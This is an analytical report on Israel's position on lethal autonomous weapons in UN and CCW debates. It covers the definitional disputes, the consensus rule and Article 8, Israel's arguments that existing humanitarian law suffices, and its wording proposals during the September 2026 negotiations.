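# Israel's position on lethal autonomous weapons in UN and CCW debates

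## The forums, the proposed treaty and the records of Israel's position

Israel opposes a new treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. It holds that existing international law is enough to govern them. It wants states to keep discussing them in Geneva, among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any one party can block a decision.

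In a short submission to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, Israel described international humanitarian law (IHL) as "a sufficient legal framework" for any future use of LAWS in armed conflict. IHL governs how the parties to a conflict may fight. It requires them to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions when they attack. States agree that IHL applies to LAWS but disagree about whether it is sufficient.

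### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

A crew using a loitering munition against air defences launches it towards an area where they expect to find enemy radars. The munition circles there, comparing incoming signals with a stored library of radar emissions, and when it registers a match it dives on the source and explodes. People chose the area, time and type of target, but not the particular radar, which perhaps nobody knew was there at launch.

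The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, describes autonomous weapons in its June 2026 paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The radar-seeking munition fits this description, but states have not agreed on any definition. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's summary of governments' submissions, records several disagreements, most of which apply to this munition.

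States disagree about the word "lethal", which Israel insists on keeping. A munition that homes in on equipment may well kill the people operating it. Some states want to keep the word because it refers to a system's capability to apply lethal force. Others reply that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, that the word has no basis in international humanitarian law, and that force can break the law without killing anyone.

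Several states would exclude automatic anti-aircraft and missile defences already in service from the category, on the grounds that these are defensive, that their algorithms are deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), and that armed forces have used them for decades without legal controversy. This argument only partly applies to the radar-seeking munition, because its signal-matching could be just as deterministic but it is a weapon of attack. States also disagree on whether a weapon must use artificial intelligence to belong in the category, which matching signals against a library of radar signals hardly requires.

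The hardest disagreement is over how much a human must do before a weapon stops being autonomous. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva talks, asked whether an operator who takes a device out of its box has intervened. He answered "Probably not" but acknowledged that the line is difficult to draw.

A wide definition of lethal autonomous weapons would bring existing arsenals under any new rules, while a narrow one might cover only weapons that nobody has built yet. A government's view of a treaty may depend on which definition it expects. Some states therefore want to settle the definition first, while others think negotiators can write it as they draft the prohibitions.

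### How the Convention works

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict conventional weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties, called High Contracting Parties, include all the major military powers, a point stressed by in den Bosch. The main treaty contains mostly general provisions, while five protocols restrict fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Supporters of a LAWS treaty often point to the protocol on blinding lasers, because states agreed to it before the weapon had spread.

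Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Under Article 4 of the treaty, reproduced in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), a state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and may accept others at any time. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. A protocol on LAWS therefore could not bind Israel without its consent. By objecting in Geneva, Israel can influence whether such a protocol is created, and thus any pressure that a widely accepted text would put on states outside it.

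The CCW's parties decide by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A single objection can therefore block a decision. In March 2022, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that discusses LAWS, had five days to meet, but Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The group lost two days to procedure and spent the other three in closed informal sessions.

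The CCW's Review Conferences, normally held every five years, set the next mandate. At the December 2021 conference, most parties called for a binding instrument. A minority opposed one, including Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Human Rights Watch, and the conference settled on a mandate to "consider proposals".

In den Bosch makes a serious argument for consensus, preferring a slower agreement that includes everyone to a quick one that few militarily significant states support. Human Rights Watch answers that those states have used consensus as a veto, and that the weapons are arriving in the meantime.

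### Ways round an objector

Article 8 of the CCW lets any party propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, then asks all the parties whether to hold a conference on the proposal. If a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, the Secretary-General must promptly convene one and invite all states, including those outside the CCW.

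Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by the main campaign coalition for a treaty, recommends that a majority of parties call a conference if consensus fails. It gives the threshold as 65 parties, which is consistent with the treaty text because 65 is the smallest majority of 128. The campaign also counted 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft, one more than required. However, their readiness to negotiate does not mean they have agreed to call a conference over the objections of the United States and Russia.

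The briefing is less helpful on what happens once the conference opens. Under Article 8 the conference "may agree" on new protocols, which states must adopt "in the same manner as this Convention". The article contains no voting rule. An opponent could argue that this phrase requires consensus to adopt a protocol, and a supporter could reply that a conference open to all states sets its own rules of procedure. Article 8 removes the veto over starting negotiations, but it is unclear whether it also removes the veto over adopting a protocol.

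Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly in New York, and a majority can adopt a resolution even if other states object. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee, where all members vote, and then to the full Assembly for a second vote. These resolutions are recommendations and are not legally binding.

The General Assembly can still start work on LAWS. Resolution 78/241, of December 2023, led the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on LAWS in 2024, and resolution 79/62 led to informal consultations in New York in 2025. The Assembly can also start treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Or states can negotiate outside the UN framework, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. All of these treaties, like a CCW protocol, bind only the states that join.

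Governments disagree about this choice of venue as well as about the rules themselves. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* describes a split between states that would discuss LAWS only within the CCW and those that would pursue a treaty elsewhere, for instance in the Assembly. Israel is in the first group, and warned in its 2024 submission that initiatives outside the CCW could fragment discussion of the subject.

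### The treaty that supporters want

Most proposals follow a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but states disagree about which weapons to prohibit. According to the United Nations digest, "many States" would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law. Several governments say such weapons are already unlawful, in which case the first tier would mostly restate existing obligations. The ICRC would go further and prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. For the second tier, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. The radar-seeking munition would probably fall into the second tier, so it would be lawful but subject to limits on where and how long it may circle.

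The best-known demand for such a treaty is a joint appeal made on 5 October 2023 by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* asked states to open negotiations on a binding instrument and to conclude them by 2026. Some later press reports wrongly give 2026 as the date for starting negotiations, which would be a much weaker demand. The deadline had no legal force and lay outside the GGE's mandate. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that in den Bosch was telling Reuters by March 2026 that states would realistically miss it. Guterres and Spoljaric still renewed the appeal that August.

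Governments fall into three rough camps:

- **Treaty supporters** want binding prohibitions and restrictions; Stop Killer Robots counts 130 such states.
- **States open on legal form** would accept either a political or a binding instrument, or want a shared reading of existing law before they choose.
- **Opponents**, among them Israel, Russia and the United States, see no need for a binding instrument.

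The figure of 130 is a campaign's running total of states that have ever expressed support. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report on the Review Conference of November 2026, put the number of supporters there at around 100. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes the campaign's director, who counted only about a dozen opponents. Among the opponents, Human Rights Watch in 2022 distinguished Russia, which rejected any new rules, from military powers that preferred voluntary commitments such as manuals and codes of practice.

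### Timeline

The CCW's discussions began with three informal meetings of experts, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates to 2014, 2015 and 2016.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | First CCW expert meeting on LAWS |
| 2016 | Fifth Review Conference creates the GGE |
| 2017 | GGE begins work |
| December 2021 | Sixth Review Conference |
| 5 October 2023 | UN and ICRC call for a treaty by 2026 |
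| 2023 | CCW parties give the GGE a three-year mandate |
| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly adopts resolution 78/241 |
| July 2024 | Secretary-General's report |
| 2025 | Informal consultations in New York |
| September 2026 | GGE agrees a set of elements for a possible instrument |
| 16–21 November 2026 | Seventh Review Conference |

The 2023 mandate called for the GGE to produce "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Treaty supporters and opponents could both accept this wording because it left open whether the instrument would be a protocol or something weaker.

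### Statements, conduct, votes and endorsements

Israel's statements, conduct in negotiations, votes and endorsements of non-binding declarations are all evidence of what it wants.

Only Israel's statements reliably contain its reasons, which vote tallies cannot convey. In its 2024 submission, for instance, Israel wrote that it finds no requirement of "human control" in international law and does not regard such control as an end in itself. But a government writes a submission for an audience, and may take a firmer line in it than it would hold in a negotiation. Israel's claim that existing law suffices therefore leaves open whether it would refuse a mild new instrument or merely prefer to do without one.

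Conduct in negotiation is better evidence on that point, because delegations have to say which words they want removed and which they can tolerate. But outsiders see only part of it. Much of the bargaining happens in informal sessions, and some of the fullest public accounts come from groups that favour a treaty, such as Reaching Critical Will, which monitors CCW meetings and indexes its coverage in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. Consensus also makes it hard to judge how far any one state was responsible for an outcome. Four named states opposed a binding protocol in December 2021, but the outcome does not show whether Israel would have held out alone. When the GGE agreed its set of elements in September 2026, consensus required only that Israel not object, and a delegation may decline to object to a text it does not much like.

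Votes in the General Assembly are public and dated, so they can be compared across states and years. A government that votes against a resolution on LAWS may object to the idea of a treaty, to a single paragraph, or to the Assembly taking up the matter at all, and the vote alone does not show which. Sometimes the government gives its reason in an explanation of vote, which is a spoken or written statement. Comparing votes across years also requires comparing the drafts, since a government may change its vote only because the text changed.

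Endorsements commit a government to the least. Declarations such as the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, create no legal duties, so a government that joins one shows what language it will accept when it isn't legally bound, and it may well refuse the same language in a treaty. A missing endorsement is harder to interpret, because a government may object to the content, the timing or the other endorsers, and it rarely has to give its reason.

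## What Israel argues, and the replies

Israel has explained its position in a few short texts. The 2024 submission is the most comprehensive, although it has only ten paragraphs. Earlier statements by Israeli diplomats in Geneva explain some points more fully, especially people's role in building and launching the weapons.

### Whether existing law is enough

Israel regards existing law as sufficient for other new kinds of warfare as well as for LAWS. In *Status of Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949*, a speech for Israel at the UN, Sarah Weiss Ma’udi (2020) said that existing rules are robust enough for "today's emerging challenges", and gave cyberspace and outer space as examples.

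What counts as existing law varies from state to state. Israel is a party to the CCW and to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which mainly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. It has not joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which sets out the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in the most detail. Israel accepts the parts of the Protocol that it regards as customary law, the rules that bind all states because states generally follow them as a matter of obligation. Weiss Ma’udi named several articles that Israel does not regard as customary, on matters such as environmental damage and combatant status, and mentioned "a considerable number" of others without listing them. The named articles do not contain the basic targeting rules, but without a full list there is some doubt about which rules Israel regards as customary.

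The gap matters most for weapons reviews. Article 36 of the Protocol, which the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* reproduces, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". It does not bind Israel, but Israel conducts reviews anyway. Maya Yaron (2016), in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told the CCW experts that binding military directives require a review before the formal approval of any weapon project. A military lawyer asks three things:

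- whether forces can use the weapon discriminately;
- whether the weapon is calculated to cause unnecessary suffering;
- whether a treaty that Israel has joined, or customary law, already prohibits or restricts that category of weapon.

The lawyer considers the weapon's planned uses in normal circumstances and need not foresee misuse. If the weapon is lawful only under certain restrictions, those restrictions must go into the orders that govern its use.

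Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026), describes these reviews as functionally similar to those under Article 36. The main difference is that Israel's armed forces can rewrite their own directives, whereas a party to the Protocol that stopped reviewing weapons would breach a treaty. Some lawyers think every state has a duty to conduct reviews anyway, since a government can hardly avoid using illegal weapons without checking which ones are illegal. Israel calls reviews the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons, yet it acknowledges no treaty duty to conduct them. A LAWS protocol with a review clause would therefore repeat an existing treaty obligation for many states but create a new one for Israel, if it joined.

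The ICRC replies to the claim that existing law is sufficient by pointing out that a target's status can change between launch and impact. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while. Forces may attack the bus while it carries troops, but it regains its protection once it returns to purely civilian use, and an autonomous weapon might still strike it after that. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

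Israel could answer that existing law already forbids an attack on the empty bus, and that commanders need only obey it. That seems right as a statement of the law, and the ICRC describes its proposed rules as "additional and complementary to existing IHL". The dispute is over whether each commander should judge such risks case by case or states should rule out the riskiest uses in advance.

Israel's claim also covers only armed conflict. The ICRC warns that police forces might acquire autonomous weapons that target people, and notes that human rights law permits force in policing only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a September statement to the GGE, asked that any eventual instrument refer to human rights law. Israel has elsewhere resisted mixing human rights law with the law of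 armed conflict. In comments to the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, Israel (2022) complained that draft principles on the environment in wartime blurred the boundary between the two.

### Context and human control

Israel considers it "problematic" to judge the legality of LAWS by their capabilities without considering the operational context and the type and level of human input. It distinguishes between whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and whether a particular attack with it is unlawful. A rifle can be used lawfully in a battle or unlawfully in a massacre, and Israel wants states to think about autonomous weapons in the same way.

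Asaf Segev (2019), in *Human Element in the use of lethal force*, gave Israel's fullest account of the human role in autonomous weapons. In this account, people determine during development how the system will operate, and they test, review and approve it for particular circumstances. Whoever decides to use the weapon is responsible for using it lawfully and, if the law requires it, should confine it to a specific perimeter or a limited time. Segev's account therefore places human judgment in both the development and the use of the weapon, even if nobody approves the individual strike.

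Israel also argues that states should not treat concepts such as control, responsibility, foreseeability, predictability and reliability as rules of IHL or base prohibitions on them. In its 2024 submission, it distinguished these concepts from the primary rules of IHL, which govern what the parties may and may not do in war. In its view, the concepts may help a commander apply the primary rules, or may belong to other fields such as criminal law. Israel applies this view when it denies that the law requires "human control". It drew a similar line in its earlier comments on the environmental principles, where it complained that the Commission had mixed legal obligations with practical suggestions.

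Take, purely as an illustration, a radar-seeking munition that a crew releases once over empty sea and once over a town.

| | Over empty sea | Over a town |
|---|---|---|
| **Israel's reasoning** | The launch is lawful if the crew has good grounds to expect only enemy warships. | The weapon is still lawful in itself. The crew must weigh the likely civilian harm, and must narrow the area or time, or hold fire, if the law requires it. |
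| **What a rule on predictability would add** | The state must have shown in tests that the munition recognises its targets reliably. The launch would probably pass. | The crew may not launch if it cannot anticipate and limit the effects, for instance because it does not know which roof the radar is on. |
| **What a rule on human control would add** | The crew must set limits on area and duration and be able to call the munition off, although no civilian is near. | The crew has the same duties, whether or not the commander thinks them necessary. |

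Existing law and a fixed rule on human control may well both forbid the launch over the town. A commander who cannot tell whether the radar stands on a barracks or a block of flats cannot make the proportionality judgment that existing law already requires. A fixed rule would mainly make violations there easier to prove, since investigators can establish whether a munition had a time limit more easily than what a commander expected. The two approaches differ more at sea, and Israel's objection is most persuasive there, because a strict rule would outlaw a munition without an abort link even though it endangered no civilians.

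Many governments read the law differently from Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) quotes the chair's summary of a September 2020 GGE meeting, which recorded a "widely held view that IHL requires human control, involvement or judgement". Israel and other states had submitted written commentaries beforehand. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control", and Italy argued that only human judgment can make the assessments that IHL requires.

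This is weaker evidence about existing law than it may look. "Involvement or judgement" is broad enough to include Israel's own view, and a phrase does not become law just because many delegations use it. But states negotiate treaties to create new obligations, so even if Israel is right about the present law, that does not settle whether to add to it. Israel also objects that prohibitions built on these concepts would cause many legal and practical problems, which it did not list. The ICRC replies that the predictability provisions in the GGE's draft put into practice IHL's existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Yaron herself had said that a weapon "should be reliable and its operation should be predictable". Israel apparently wants weapons to be predictable but does not want predictability to become a legal test.

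One weakness of the argument from context is that transferring a weapon does not transfer the commander's judgment. The ICRC warns that other states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people. Mako makes a similar point about Israeli exports, whose buyers have different training and oversight. According to Mako, Israeli manufacturers rely mostly on operators who watch sensor feeds and can abort an attack, although some Harpy-family munitions also have a more autonomous mode for attacking radar emitters. During jamming or fast, intense combat, an operator may lose the link or misread the scene, and the weapon itself then has few technical safeguards.

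### Humanitarian benefits, lethality and caution

Israel also argues that LAWS may serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations, and that armed forces can use them to uphold IHL. In *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, a statement to the 2019 meeting of CCW parties, Michal Maayan cited better precision, less collateral damage and lower risk to combatants and civilians. This is plausible for some weapons, since a munition that homes in on a radar may kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage against the same site. The ICRC accepts that autonomous attacks on objects such as tanks and military radars carry a significantly lower risk of hitting something civilian than attacks on objects that are only temporarily military targets.

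However, neither Maayan nor the 2024 submission gave figures or an example, and the argument is mainly one against a ban on all autonomous weapons. A two-tier treaty would let states keep precise systems that they can control, which are the most likely to deliver the benefits Israel describes.

Israel's only stated reason for keeping the word "lethal" is that the GGE has focused on lethal systems since it began. The ICRC seems willing to accept the word, despite the objection that force can break the law without killing anyone. It uses "autonomous weapon systems" in its own argument, but the new prohibition it proposed in August 2026 refers to "LAWS", and it called the draft's characterization of LAWS "workable and principled". The word would matter more if a government later used it to argue that a munition aimed at equipment falls outside the rules.

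Israel argues for caution on the grounds that technology keeps changing, and that states' understanding and expectations of it may change too. Maayan put this more strongly in 2019, saying that the discussion concerned "weapons that do not yet exist" and that incremental progress was therefore "the only responsible way to go". She also said Israel would find it difficult to support a proposal to expand the GGE's work to 30 days.

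Whether the weapons existed in 2019 depends on the definition, since radar-seeking munitions were already on the market. The argument for caution has also weakened with time. By September 2026 states had discussed the subject in the CCW for twelve years, and Human Rights Watch told the GGE that the group could adopt the draft and leave the remaining changes for negotiations. Israel can fairly say that a rule drafted too early may fit the technology badly. But if states wait until the technology settles, armed forces may already have bought the weapons and planned around them, which would make restrictions harder to agree on.

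### The choice of forum

Israel argues that the subject should stay in the CCW because the forum focuses on IHL, brings together military, legal and technical experts, and can balance military necessity against humanitarian considerations. It warns of fragmentation from outside initiatives that lack the CCW's consensus rule and wide participation. It also credits the CCW with the achievements on conventional weapons that have had "the greatest practical effect on the ground".

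That last claim is debatable, because states negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. Israel has joined neither ban. According to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, Israel opposed any discussion in the CCW about regulating cluster munitions until 2008, the year other states concluded their ban. Israel expressed regret when the CCW failed to adopt its own protocol in 2011, but has not proposed further CCW talks on these weapons. Israel may therefore accept a CCW protocol in some circumstances. The coincidence of dates in 2008 is also evidence, though weak, that a rival process can push the CCW to act rather than merely fragment its work.

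Treaty supporters' main objection to the CCW is still that its consensus rule allows a veto. Panama made this complaint at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States sided with Israel on the choice of forum, saying that the CCW has the necessary expertise and "all of the key countries". In 2021, Human Rights Watch had proposed that states try the CCW first and go elsewhere if it refused a negotiating mandate. This meets part of Israel's concern, since supporters would start a rival process only after the CCW had failed.

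### How the emphasis has shifted

Israel's broad position has changed little, but its emphasis has shifted. In 2016 and 2019 its diplomats mostly described how human judgment would always be part of developing and using LAWS. The 2024 submission does not use the phrase "human judgment". It mentions "human input" briefly and argues at greater length that the law does not require human control. Yaron had presented predictability as a goal of testing, but the submission lists it among the concepts that states should not turn into rules. Israel also no longer says that the weapons do not exist, although it still writes of their "future use".

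These statements are compatible, since a government can favour human judgment in practice while opposing a legal duty to exercise a particular form of control. One likely reason for the shift, though Israel has not stated it, is that by 2024 the GGE had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, so a loose phrase could become an obligation. The shift does not mean that Israel has abandoned the earlier language. In September 2026, Mako still described human judgment across the weapon's life cycle as part of Israel's official position.

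### How others explain Israel's position

None of these Israeli texts mentions arms exports or names an adversary. Liran Antebi's *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), published by the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, treats both as central. Antebi argues that Israel has "no incentive to support a preemptive ban" or any restriction on its future fighting beyond what international law already requires, because it faces serious security threats and new limits might not bind its enemies. Iran, for example, is outside the CCW, and even states inside it could decline to join a new protocol.

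Israel also has a considerable commercial stake. It was the world's leading exporter of unmanned aerial systems for part of the decade before Antebi's article appeared. It makes the Harpy and Harop, both radar-seeking loitering munitions, and Antebi cites foreign sources that list China, Germany, India, South Korea, Turkey and Azerbaijan among the buyers of such systems. Antebi warns that the UN debate could lead to a ban on them.

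Antebi also recommends that Israel work with or through like-minded states such as the United States, because Israel's vulnerable international standing would make it hard to hold an official position at odds with most CCW members. Antebi adds that Israel should consider adopting its own public rules on autonomous weapons, partly to show responsibility, while keeping the right to cancel them if events required. Israel could not withdraw from a treaty obligation so easily, which may help to explain why a government would prefer domestic rules.

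Antebi is sympathetic to Israel's security concerns, so hostility cannot explain this reading. But the article is an outside researcher's advice about Israel's interests, and it does not document how officials reached their position. It shows that Israel had strong self-interested reasons to oppose a treaty in 2018, though not that those reasons were decisive.

The State of Palestine made a harsher charge at the September 2026 meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that states develop and test autonomous weapons and other new targeting systems mostly on populations of the Global South, "including on the Palestinian people", before marketing them as "battle-tested". The delegate did not name Israel in that sentence, but had accused it by name minutes earlier over other weapons in Gaza. The delegate called for a treaty prohibiting systems that target people.

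The statement did not identify a particular autonomous weapon, test or sale. Mako partly supports the claim, writing that continuous operational demand has steered Israeli industry towards systems it can refine in combat, and that these systems have combat records and a large export market. This makes a commercial interest in combat use plausible, but it does not show that Israel uses Palestinians as test subjects or opposes a treaty to protect those sales. Even if such a motive were proven, governments would still have to answer Israel's legal arguments on their merits.

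## What Israel has done in the Geneva negotiations

Since 2024 the GGE has worked from a draft, so Israel has had to present its arguments as proposals for specific wording. Most of the proposals on the public record would loosen the text. Israel also joined the consensus on the result, praised it and said it was ready to continue.

### From guiding principles to a draft

In 2019 the GGE agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. They affirm that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that people remain responsible, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. States should consider that responsibility across the weapon's whole life cycle, from design and testing to use. In March of that year Israel (2019) supported this approach, urging the group to keep looking at the life cycle "rather than focusing only on a limited slice of the process" and citing the 2018 draft principles.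 Later, at the annual meeting of CCW parties, it welcomed the group's work.

The principles were easy for Israel to accept because they created no duties and one of them describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject. By 2026 Israel was using the life-cycle idea to argue that no one needs to make a new legal determination each time a force uses one of these weapons.

The 2023 mandate went further, requiring the group to work on elements of an instrument and to take the CCW's existing protocols into account. Neither Israel nor any other party blocked it, even though the reference to the protocols points towards a treaty. Norway has since emphasised the word "instrument", saying that the parties wanted more than some elements on LAWS in general, while Israel emphasises the proviso "without prejudging its nature".

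In den Bosch put forward the rolling text, his running draft of the elements, at the second session of 2024. Under the December 2025 version, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), states would limit the area in which a weapon operates and the number of attacks it can make on its own. They would ensure that it could not significantly change its mission without human intervention, and that they could deactivate it in time or it would disable itself. They would also confine it to military objects inside a defined perimeter. The radar-seeking munition could probably meet most of these conditions, since it strikes only once and searches only for military equipment.

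Many states were ready to settle for the draft. A group of them called it "a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate" in the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). On 31 August 2026, as the final session opened, Brazil repeated this on behalf of a group that included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, and added that the draft could serve as a basis for negotiations. Israel is not among the states Brazil names in the transcript (United Nations, 2026).

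That absence is only slight evidence. The UN makes these transcripts by automatic speech recognition and does not treat them as official records. Brazil names 39 parties in this one but gave the total as 47 a week later, so either more states joined or the software missed some. In a later UN transcript, "control and human judgment", the most disputed phrase of the final week, appears at one point as "controlling human judgment".

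### Which weapons the text would cover

The draft characterized a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session on 1 September, Israel welcomed the chair's addition of "with lethal force" to this text, which met its 2024 demand that the talks stay on lethal systems. Belgium feared that the words would exclude some weapons, such as cyber weapons, and Norway and Canada preferred "force" alone. Japan saw little danger, because another clause made clear that a system counts as a LAWS even if its use kills nobody.

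Israel also preferred wording that described components operating together "to" identify targets, rather than components that "can" do so. Greece agreed, while the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada and Japan wanted to keep "can". The difference could matter for a munition with both a supervised and an autonomous mode. Such a munition clearly can select its own targets, but a government could dispute whether that is its purpose.

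The draft's more important clause exempted any system for which the people planning or carrying out the attack had themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. Brazil wanted the exemption to apply only if they had also determined the moment of engagement or, in a later version, its circumstances. It argued that otherwise a weapon could be exempt because someone had named its target, even if the operators did not know the conditions in which it would strike. Israel wanted the reference to the moment deleted. It argued that the essential question is who determines the target, and that the critical judgment is complete once a person has done so.

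Norway gave an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate as an example of a specific target. If a crew sent a munition after that vehicle and it found the vehicle two hours later outside a school, Israel's wording would exclude the weapon from the text, whereas Brazil's condition might include it. IHL would apply to the attack either way, which matters most to Israel, but under Israel's wording the text's extra safeguards would not. Brazil's concern seems well founded. China also objected to the word "moment", pointing out that some weapons lie in wait until something triggers them, so their operators can't know the moment in advance, yet nobody had considered these weapons autonomous.

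### Control and human judgment

The same day, the group turned to the paragraphs on the human role. In den Bosch had offered a package that changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", because several delegations disliked having "human" directly before "control". In return, a second sentence allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" from an attack's anticipated effects that the attack will comply with IHL.

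Israel accepted the first half and objected to the second. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, it said the old phrase invited readers to assume "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". It objected that the second sentence might require a human determination for each use, although a state may already have built its judgment into the weapon's design, limits and mission plan. Israel proposed instead to allow both forms of control on the condition that the use of LAWS "will comply with applicable IHL".

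Read literally, this wording is stricter than the chair's, because it requires actual compliance and not just someone's belief in it. In practice it would probably be looser, because no particular person would have to determine compliance, and an investigator could not ask who had done so. Israel said that the paragraph should concern the legal outcome and leave states to decide how to reach it. But some of the law is about the decisions themselves. The United Kingdom noted that the rules on precautions require judgments about expected effects and military advantage. The United States, which also rejected a specific determination of compliance, accepted that the law requires people to make certain judgments in good faith.

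Other states thought that the chair's sentence demanded too little. Pakistan warned that a commander could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if nobody could then restrain the weapon. Ireland proposed requiring that people remain able to act on their judgment while the system operates. Israel had "serious concerns" about this proposal. Singapore had a similar worry and gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control, only that people be able to act on a new judgment when the law calls for one.

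Israel made four other requests that afternoon:

- **Applicable law.** The text should refer only to IHL and not to international law more broadly. Israel could consider an American compromise, "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict".
- **Measures of control.** The list of measures, such as limits on a weapon's targets and area, should contain things that states "can include, where appropriate". Canada also denied that the measures were cumulative obligations. The ICRC, which spoke before both of them, had argued that the list set no numerical limits and was already a minimum, so that making it optional would empty it.
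- **Command and ethics.** One measure combined a responsible chain of command with an assessment of legal and ethical considerations. Israel found the mixture confusing and wanted to keep only the first sentence.
- **Changes to the mission.** The draft barred a weapon from changing its mission parameters unless a human made or authorized the change. Israel wanted to bar only changes that would violate IHL.

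On the last point, Israel argued that a system may lawfully update itself within limits that people set beforehand, without human involvement at the time. The concern is reasonable for a munition that has lost its radio link. But the draft did not clearly require real-time authorization, and Türkiye suggested a narrower change that would let a human authorize the later use of the modified system. Israel's wording would have added little to the existing duty to obey IHL.

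All of this follows the 2024 argument that control is a means of complying with the law, not a separate rule. However, Israel did move a little by proposing a paragraph which states that control and human judgment "are needed" to uphold compliance with IHL. This suggests that Israel was open to some common language on the human role.

### What the group kept and what it dropped

On Thursday 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft. He had removed a paragraph because some delegations would not accept the treaty word "shall", and changing it to "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. The paragraphs on control and human judgment went to an informal meeting that evening, as he explains in that day's United Nations transcript.

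The group adopted its report at the end of the Friday session, which ran into early Saturday. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement that day, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), while campaign groups accused leading countries of stalling.

In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference on 8 September. It characterizes LAWS, affirms that IHL applies together with related prohibitions, and requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. It also includes measures on responsibility, accountability, and reducing risk during the weapon's life cycle. Delegations disagreed about how much of the two-tier approach had survived. India and Spain found it in the report, but Cuba regretted its absence. The ICRC expressed disappointment, saying that the report mostly restates general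 rules of IHL and lacks specific guidance for the people who develop and use the weapons.

Brazil, Ireland and Norway listed what had been removed. The table shows their lists and the chair's summary alongside Israel's arguments, including those in its 2024 submission and its 2025 submission on military AI.

| Subject | What Israel argued | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | IHL only, but open to the American compromise | Referred to international law applicable in armed conflict |
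| Human role | Control and human judgment support compliance but are not a separate legal rule | Required both, in order to ensure compliance |
| Accountability | States shall ensure it under applicable law | Kept measures on it |
| Changes to the mission | Bar only those that would violate IHL | Dropped the requirement of human authorization |
| Ethical considerations | Remove them from the measure on command | Dropped references to ethical perspectives |
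| Predictability and reliability | States should not turn them into rules | Dropped both, along with traceability |
| Legal reviews | States should take steps such as reviews | Dropped reviews after modification |

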